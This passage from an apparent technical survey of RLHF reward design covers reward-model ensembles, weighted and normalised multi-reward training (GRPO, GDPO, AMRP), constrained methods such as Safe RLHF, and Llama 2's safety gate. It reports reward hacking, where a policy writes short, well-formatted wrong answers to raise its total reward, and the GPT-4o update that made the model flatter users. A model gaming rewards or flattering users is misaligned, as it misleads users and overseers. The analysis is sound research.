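Combining reward models from different developers might make their errors less similar, but would not guarantee that the errors are independent. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from five families on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit reward models. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but several scored below chance on particular kinds of alteration. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the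 good response only 21% of the time and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B 40%. Averaging these two models' scores would probably preserve this error. Other weaknesses varied between models, so a mixed ensemble could help with those.

### A more favourable result with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, as Gao and colleagues had done with a slightly smaller one, and flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Besides the mean and the minimum, they tested

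mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final ground-truth score over single models by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a KL penalty to stop overoptimisation completely, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

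The two studies' designs explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favours no feature of a response. An ensemble could probably cancel these errors more easily than those of human labellers, who may consistently prefer longer or more polished text. Coste and colleagues also measured success with the same model that had supplied the labels, so if that model overrated long responses, longer responses would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and checked directly for changes in features such as length and the use of lists.

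In these studies, ensembles usually beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues show that cautious optimization works well against errors that differ between reward models, but their experiment was unlikely to detect flaws that the reward models share with the ground-truth model.

### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this computation by giving one network three output layers, each producing a score. In PPO, this performed about as well as three separate reward models, though sharing a network limits how much the errors in the scores can differ.

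In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, then averaged the models' parameters instead of their scores. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. On summarisation, a policy trained with the averaged model beat a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the study's automated measure of preference.

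Parameter averaging works only because the models share their pretraining. Networks trained from scratch can store the same feature in different places, so averaging them would mix unrelated parameters. Averaging therefore can't be used on models with different pretraining seeds, and ensembles of such models gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters keeps what the runs have in common and weakens whatever each has memorised from wrong labels. By the same reasoning, averaging would also keep a preference for length if every run had learned one. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, averaging more models delayed the fall in quality during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it.

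*Rewarded soups* (2023) uses the same arithmetic to trade off different goals. It averages the parameters of policies trained on different rewards, and varying the weight on each policy changes the trade-off.

More recent methods try to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of a response's advantage, because a wrong sign makes training reinforce a bad response or suppress a good one. They compute the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the sign,

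Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group average,

and multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.4, but their features are 2 and 8 units from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.05, so with an ε of 0.04 the trainer keeps 80% of the first advantage and 20% of the second.

In tests on Reddit summaries and general instructions, this method usually achieved higher win rates than the alternatives, including an ensemble with Coste and colleagues' variance penalty. These tests again used a reward model as the judge, in place of the ground truth. The method also covers only changes to the final layer, so it can miss errors in the features that the rest of the network computes.

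*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar responses in best-of-N selection. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features, and a large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those the second network was trained on. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, predicting these features worked much better than predicting those of a random network. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, unfamiliarity can signal an error that every reward model would make. But an excellent answer can also be unfamiliar, so the penalty may discourage real improvements.

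### Learning from several imperfect sources

Reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same labels, but a developer may also have feedback from crowdworkers, experts and judge models. If all this feedback concerns the same goal, more reliable sources should get more weight. Suppose one estimate of a response's value is 2, with a typical error of 1, and another is 5, with a typical error of 2. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives 2.6, while a simple average gives 3.5.

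Baur and colleagues apply this idea in their simulated tasks by treating each type of feedback as an observation of one hidden reward function R. Their method estimates

P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(stops | R).

Each term describes how a person with reward function R would give one type of feedback. For instance, a person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its poor choices accumulate. The developer doesn't have to set weights for the different types by hand. However, multiplying the terms assumes that their errors are independent once R is known, so a bias that appears in both ratings and comparisons would count twice.

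In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove how much additional sources can help when each may be biased. In each of K episodes, each of M sources gives one label comparing the behaviour of the learner's policy with that of a fixed reference policy. The analysis assumes a single ideal judge. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour may differ from the ideal judge's by a total of at most ω over the K episodes. Regret is the gap between the best policy's chance of beating the reference policy and the learner's chance, summed over all episodes.

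If the learner knows how its environment responds to actions, the paper's algorithm has a regret of roughly

√(K/M) + ω,

ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the task's complexity. The √(K/M) term comes from random noise and shrinks as sources are added, while ω comes from bias and does not. With 10,000 episodes, 4 sources and an ω of 10, the formula gives 60. Increasing the number of sources to 16 reduces it to 35. But a source with a constant bias of 5 percentage points would need an ω of 500, and the same increase would then reduce the result only from 550 to 525. More sources stop helping much once ω exceeds about √(K/M), which is 50 with 4 sources.

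The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the ω term in the worst case. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one action to the reference 51% of the time and another 50% of the time, but every source labels both at random. The learner cannot determine which action is better, however many sources it consults. If it picks the worse action in half of the 10,000 episodes, its regret is 50.

Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can raise regret much higher, to as much as about ω√K, or 1,000 in the example where ω is 10. To avoid this, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the reward functions that still fit the data disagree most. Its guarantee requires the developer to supply an upper bound on ω, which is hard to know in practice. The paper includes no experiments.

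Shi and colleagues leave cases with several true goals to future work. They count every departure from the ideal judge as an imperfection, so if one psychiatrist prioritises safety and another prioritises keeping the user engaged, at least one of them adds to ω, even if both judge carefully.

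## Weighted sums of different goals

When scores measure different goals, such as accuracy and brevity, they have no common value for an average to estimate. Most developers add them up anyway. They turn a response's reward profile, the list of its separate scores, into one number:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is the score for one goal and each w is its weight. This step is scalarisation, and developers usually keep the weights fixed throughout training. The weights look like a list of priorities, but a policy trained on the sum can neglect the most important goal even when every score is sound.

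### Scores on different scales

A weight multiplies the differences between scores, so a score that varies widely can affect the sum more than one with a much larger weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and its scores typically differ by 0.1 between responses, while brevity has a weight of 0.1 and its scores typically differ by 2. A typical difference in accuracy then changes the sum by 0.09 and one in brevity changes it by 0.2, so brevity decides most comparisons despite its small weight.

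The scale of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistently labellers agree. If they pick the safer of two responses 95% of the time, the fitted scores differ by 2.9. If they pick the more helpful one 70% of the time, the scores differ by 0.85. A sum with equal weights would count this difference in safety about 3.5 times as much as the difference in helpfulness, although the labels show only that labellers agree more about safety.

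The usual remedy is standardisation, which subtracts a score's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Typical differences are then about the same size for every goal, and the weights work as intended. But the standard deviation depends on which responses the developer measures. If nearly all of them are safe, the safety scores barely vary, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation lets trivial differences in safety have a large effect on the weighted sum. The standard deviation also changes as the policy learns, so recalculating it during training changes how much a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another.

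### Less credit for scores that are already high

Standardisation still lets a very high score on one goal make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, address this by replacing each Bradley–Terry score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The term σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a labeller would prefer the response to the reference, which they treat as the probability that the response is good. Subtracting the reference score also cancels the unknown constant C(x), which would otherwise affect the result because the transformation is curved.

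| Score minus reference | Probability that the response is good | Transformed score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Improving a poor response now increases the reward much more than improving a good one. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01.

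Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum represents the chance that a response is good in every respect. Suppose response X has a 0.9 chance of being helpful and a 0.9 chance of being harmless, while Y has a 0.45 chance of being helpful and a 0.99 chance of being harmless. The raw scores for each response add up to 4.39. The products are 0.81 for X and 0.45 for Y, so the transformed sum favours X, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

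Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that people's judgments of whether a given response is helpful and whether it is harmless are independent. If each probability is 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true probability that the response is judged both helpful and harmless could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Separate reward models do not provide the information needed to narrow this range.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by using PPO to train a small version of PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both goals. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum of raw scores at every KL distance they tested. In runs with a single goal, the transformation also reduced the use of lists and of stock advice to consult a professional, two habits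 that raised the raw scores.

This test favours the transformed sum because it measures success on both goals at once, which that sum was designed to reward. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors. The developer must still decide how much each goal matters, because the reference scores now act as weights. With a lower reference score for harmlessness, responses reach the flat part of the curve sooner, and training then concentrates on helpfulness.

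### What GRPO loses when rewards are added

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any two unequal rewards in a group of two become advantages of −1 and 1. For example, a response might earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. If the trainer samples two responses, their advantages are the same whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. The policy therefore learns no more from a response that succeeds at both goals than from one that succeeds at only one.

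Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, change the order of these steps. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, the two cases compare as follows:

| First response (correct, format) | Second response (correct, format) | Sums | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
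|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |

In larger groups, GDPO gives more credit for whichever reward fewer responses earn. Suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor well formatted. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives the correct response 0.73 and the well-formatted ones 0.42 each. This helps if correct answers are rare and matter most, but the extra credit would go to formatting if good formatting were rarer.

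Normalising each reward separately can also lose information that a sum keeps. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.50 for style, while B scores 0.1 and 0.52. Their sums are 1.40 and 0.62, so GRPO favours A. GDPO gives A advantages of 1 for accuracy and −1 for style, and gives B the reverse. With equal weights, both totals are zero, so a difference of 0.02 in style cancels a difference of 0.8 in accuracy.

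One example Liu and colleagues use to support GDPO has a similar problem. Two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so all three sums are 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. Liu and colleagues point out that GDPO's separate advantages are not zero. But the advantages for one reward are the negatives of those for the other, so they cancel when added with equal weights, and GDPO provides no signal either.

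In experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO, though the margin varied. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and Apps is a set of programming problems.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
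| | Responses over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Apps, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 28.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| | Code that fails to run | 32.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

GDPO's 6.3-point gain over GRPO on AIME is the largest that the paper highlights, but it comes mostly from preserving accuracy, not improving it. GRPO lost nearly 7 points of accuracy while shortening the model's answers, whereas GDPO also made them much shorter but lost almost none. On Apps, GDPO reduced the share of code that failed to run but did not raise the share of tests passed.

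A simpler change, not dividing by the standard deviation, also distinguishes sums of 0 and 1 from sums of 0 and 2. In the tool-calling experiment, however, the model trained this way never learned the required format and scored 0% on it. Other researchers soon used GDPO, for example to train a model that rewrites image prompts in *APE* (2026) and a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

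### Balanced responses that no weights select

A weighted sum can rule out a balanced answer even when the scores are normalised to the same scale. Suppose a policy can give a patient one of three answers, with scores for accuracy and clarity of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If accuracy has a weight of w and clarity has a weight of 1 − w, their rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced answer the best. Changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the policy from a clear but wrong answer to an accurate one that the patient cannot follow.

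A policy that gives each extreme answer half the time has an average score of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced answer on both goals. This mix is useful to someone who wants many responses, such as a writer who asks for twenty titles and wants some funny and some informative. It doesn't help the patient, who receives only one answer and never a balanced one.

The weighted sum would select the third answer if it scored (0.6, 0.6) and the weights were roughly equal, so the problem arises only when the balanced answer scores too low on each goal. Multiplying the scores would select even the (0.4, 0.4) answer, since the products are 0, 0 and 0.16. The log-sigmoid method in effect does this with its probabilities. Another option is to maximise one goal while keeping the others above set thresholds. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies this approach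 to language models.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Even when the best response has the highest sum, the policy may never learn to produce it. It learns easy goals first, and training can then stall. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics, the model learned within about 100 steps to keep nearly all its answers under the length limit, while its accuracy fell. With the larger 7B model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share.

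Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a more severe case in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, giving equal weight to a correct answer, the required format and a length of at most about 2,800 tokens. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

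The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted answers that were wrong. These earn 2 points, while a correct answer that runs over the limit and never closes its formatting tags earns 1. The format and length checks overlap because the trainer cuts off responses at 3,000 tokens, and a truncated response usually fails both. Equal weights therefore come close to rewarding the policy twice for finishing on time.

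A short, correct and well-formatted answer would still earn the full 3 points, so the sum ranks the best response correctly. But the policy has to find such answers among its own samples. If every problem were equally hard, a group of eight responses would contain no correct answer 9% of the time at the earlier accuracy and 47% at the later one. When all eight responses are wrong but short and well formatted, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

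Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because each of the three scores measures what it should and the problem comes only from how they are combined. The training algorithm also contributed. With the same three rewards and equal weights, average accuracy on three test sets was 37.5% after GRPO, 52.5% after GDPO and 54.3% after PPO.

### Weights that change during training

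One response is to adjust the weights as training proceeds. DRBO, a method from 2025, does this using a single statistic. One version gives more weight to goals with low scores, and another gives more to goals that have recently improved. Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which combines three statistics. For each goal i, it computes

Uᵢ = shortfallᵢ × volatilityᵢ × stagnationᵢ, and wᵢ = K × Uᵢ / (U₁ + … + U_K),

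where K is the number of goals. The shortfall term is large when a goal's average score is below the average for all goals. The volatility term is large when its scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and the stagnation term when they have stopped rising or begun to fall.

Suppose all three scores are either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.1, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. With the settings used for the mathematics runs, the weights are about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.13 instead of 2, and a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns 2.87 instead of 1.

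The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over the three mathematics test sets. The last column is the average of the other three.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 79.2% |
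| DRBO, favouring recent gains | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 80.7% |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 66.8% |

Only AMRP made the model more accurate than it was before training. But its model also had the lowest format and length scores of the four trained models, and the lowest overall average. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so more answers reach the length limit before they are complete. Someone who wants correct answers would prefer the AMRP model, but a company whose software rejects badly formatted output might not.

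The method did not always require this sacrifice. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions with citations, correctness was 65.7% with AMRP and 37.4% with fixed weights, while citation quality was 85.4% and 81.0%, respectively. For general requests, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, AMRP improved the average score by less than one point out of 100.

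The main results come from single training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. AIME also counts for a third of the average accuracy in the table but has only 30 distinct problems. When the team changed AMRP's settings one at a time, average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% and was highest with the default settings. The lowest figure is well above the 37.5% for fixed equal weights but slightly below the accuracy before training.

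The comparison with fixed weights would be more informative if it included a weighting that strongly favored accuracy. The only tested weighting that favored accuracy at all gave it 1.5 and the other two goals 0.75 each, and reached 45.9%. With those weights, a wrong answer that meets both the format and length requirements earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that meets neither. A fixed weight of 2.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the others might have avoided much of the problem without an adaptive method.

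AMRP also puts more weight on whichever goal lags, even if other goals matter more. For example, if a developer added a minor reward for humour and the policy was bad at jokes, AMRP would increase the weight on humour. Developers can counter this by supplying preferred weights for AMRP to adjust, but they have to choose those weights themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a signal to a working combination can also make it worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what happened.

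The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds that the update introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies.

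Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the total by 0.4 towards flattery. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.2, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because the company has not published its actual weights. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed.

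Several tests could have caught the problem. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, the small share of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on that result, and later called this the wrong decision.

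The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval would tend to do well whether or not its advice was good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, argued in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI takes a milder view, saying the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

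### A habit traced to one reward

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger habit to a single reward. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A playful "Nerdy" personality that users could choose produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

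To find the cause, the team compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, and checked how each reward signal scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The team could not have identified the responsible signal from the total reward alone.

The trainers had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the Nerdy prompt to responses without it. Reusing the model's outputs as training examples could have spread it further, and the team found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality in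 March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so it also had the habit, despite never including the Nerdy personality.

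## Constraints, gates and trade-offs left open

A weight sets how much of one goal to give up for another, such as how much brevity to give up for a little more accuracy. Developers who cannot justify a weight can instead set a limit on one score, use different scores in different cases, or train for several weightings and let someone choose between them later. These options still depend on judgements about the goal, but some of those judgements are easier to check than a weight.

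### A limit in place of a weight

Suppose a developer wants answers to be as brief as possible, as long as their average accuracy is at least 0.8. The usual way to train for this is to turn the limit into a weighted sum whose weight changes, called the Lagrangian:

L = average brevity + μ × (average accuracy − 0.8).

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier μ, which cannot be negative, to lower it. If accuracy is below 0.8, the bracket is negative, so increasing μ lowers L without bound. If accuracy is above 0.8, L is lowest when μ is zero, where it equals the average brevity. The policy with the highest L after μ has lowered it as far as possible is therefore the briefest one that meets the accuracy limit.

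In practice, the trainer alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + step size × (0.8 − average accuracy)).

With a step size of 5 and invented accuracies, the multiplier rises while accuracy is too low and falls once it exceeds the limit:

| Update | Average accuracy | Change in μ | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
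| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.86 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

Like μ, the adaptive weights that Yuan and colleagues propose rise for a neglected goal, but each weight depends on how its goal compares with the others. μ depends only on the target for accuracy, so a developer who added a minor goal such as humour could give it a low target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a general form that combines fixed weights for some goals with multipliers for those with limits.

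A limit on an average does not protect each user. The three possible answers to the patient scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for accuracy and clarity. If the developer maximises clarity and requires an average accuracy of 0.4, the best policy gives the accurate but unclear answer 40% of the time and the clear but wrong one 60% of the time. Its average clarity is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the balanced answer. If the limit applied to every response, the best policy would always give the balanced answer.

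### Safe RLHF and its cost model

The best-known use of a limit in language-model training is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which limits harm. Crowdworkers compared responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on the harm data.

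Because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, a limit on them would be meaningless without the safe and unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss for each labelled response,

−log σ(s × cost), where s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

This makes zero the dividing line between safe and unsafe responses. A cost of 2 means an 88% probability that the response is unsafe, and a cost of −2 means 12%. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit near zero that the developer can tighten.

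Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit to cover every response, but then limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so they would pass a limit of zero even though the last response is almost certainly harmful.

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and repeated the process three times. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Based on human judgments, the final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which on the usual scale means people would prefer it in about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The limit does not account for all of the improvement, because the team also collected new labels in each round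 and, from the second round, added prompts that had provoked harmful responses.

A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the limit. Dai and colleagues subtracted a weighted cost from the reward, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the changing multiplier. GPT-4 judged these results, so they are less certain than the human ratings.

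Separating the questions also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. To give an overall preference, each labeller must decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness, and labellers probably decide this differently.

A developer can also set a minimum for helpfulness and maximise safety. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises a learned safety score while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.647. In an experiment with two candidate responses to each prompt, helpfulness on the training data rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the minimum, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The policy also met the helpfulness minimum on held-out data. This shows that the constrained optimisation works on real preference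 data, but choosing between two candidates is much easier than controlling everything a policy might write.

### When the multiplier reacts too late

Agnihotri warns that Lagrangian methods often satisfy their limits only weakly or oscillate around them. In the invented run above, for example, the multiplier μ is still 1.5 when accuracy reaches 0.8, so accuracy overshoots to 0.86. If μ then falls too far, accuracy can drop below the limit again.

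*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a related problem. The usual guarantee covers an average over the policies produced during training, but a developer releases only one policy and cannot average the parameters of a large model in the way the theory requires. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty,

λ × max(0, average cost − limit).

If λ is 5, a policy loses 1 point for exceeding the limit by 0.2 and nothing for staying below it. This penalty removes the moving multiplier, but λ again sets how much reward makes up for a violation, so a policy could still exceed the limit if doing so earned enough reward. The paper proves a bound on how far the best policy can exceed the limit.

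Other methods change the limit itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. A limit on the distribution can reject a batch that meets the limit on average cost but contains one very harmful response.

### Trusting each reward model up to a measured point

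A limit can also mark where a reward model stops being reliable. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies against a proxy reward model, the ground-truth score rose and then fell. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use "proxy point" for the proxy's score at which the ground-truth score peaks. They train a policy to bring each proxy's score to its proxy point and hold it there.

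They tested this by training GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a person's reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for the ground truth.

To find the proxy points, the team trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and recorded the reward value at which the ground-truth measure peaked. But the two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. The team therefore fitted a surface to the ground-truth measure across both rewards and used its highest point as the pair of targets, which worked better than the separate peaks.

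The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring every score to equal its target:

L = −KL + Σ ξᵢ × (scoreᵢ − targetᵢ).

Unlike μ, the multiplier ξ can be negative. If a score's target is 0.5 and the policy reaches 0.6, ξ falls, and once it drops below zero, training pushes the score back down. A weighted sum with positive weights would keep rewarding the policy for raising the score.

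This version outperformed PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when the team trained three times as long. A version that only required each score to reach its target finished slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point. The targets had to be fairly accurate. Performance improved quickly but levelled off early when the team set them 10% too low, and the policy overoptimised when they were 10% too high.

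Finding the proxy points took ten preliminary runs. To reduce this computation, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for targets during a single run, trying several pairs, measuring the results and moving towards the better pairs. The run took 256,000 steps, a fifth of the total for ten runs of 128,000 steps each. They caution that good targets lay in a small region, so the search may have started near them by luck.

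Both approaches need repeated access to the ground truth. A program supplied it in this experiment, but for medical advice each measurement would require more expert labels. The evidence also comes from one small model and two simple rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a reward model built on a language model and found that the original formula for bounding the multipliers made them react slowly, so they stayed high too long after the policy reached its target. Clipping the multipliers between −1 and 1 worked better.

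### Llama 2's gate between safety and helpfulness

A gate decides which score counts for a response. Meta gave an early published example in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a chat model trained with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The safety score applies if the developers have tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score applies. The table gives four invented cases:

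| Tagged prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 (helpfulness) |
| No | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 (safety) |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 (safety) |
| No | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 (helpfulness) |

High helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of 0.10, as it could in a weighted sum. But on untagged prompts, the gate catches only responses that score below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, and these made up only 55% of all the unsafe responses. The other 45% would pass the gate on an untagged prompt, and the trainer would score them only for helpfulness, as in the last row. Tagging risky prompts helps catch some of these responses.

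The gate also mixes scores that have different meanings. Suppose one response to an untagged prompt scores 0.14 for safety, and another is perfectly safe but scores 0.05 for helpfulness. Those scores become their rewards, so training would favour the response flagged as unsafe. A developer can prevent this by giving every response that fails the gate a lower reward than any response that passes.

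A veto in a rubric sets the reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a lenient judge gave the dangerous full-dose answer 0.51 and the safe answer 0.49. A veto on recommending the full dose would reduce the dangerous answer's score to zero, however many other criteria it met. It would also make a mistake on that criterion much more serious, because a judge that misread a safe answer as recommending the full dose would remove all its credit.

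Meta's constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO) later extended the idea of a gate by using a mixture of judges. Some are programs and others are language models, and they check each response against constraints chosen for its type of task. A response that fails a check gets no credit for a high reward-model score.

### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

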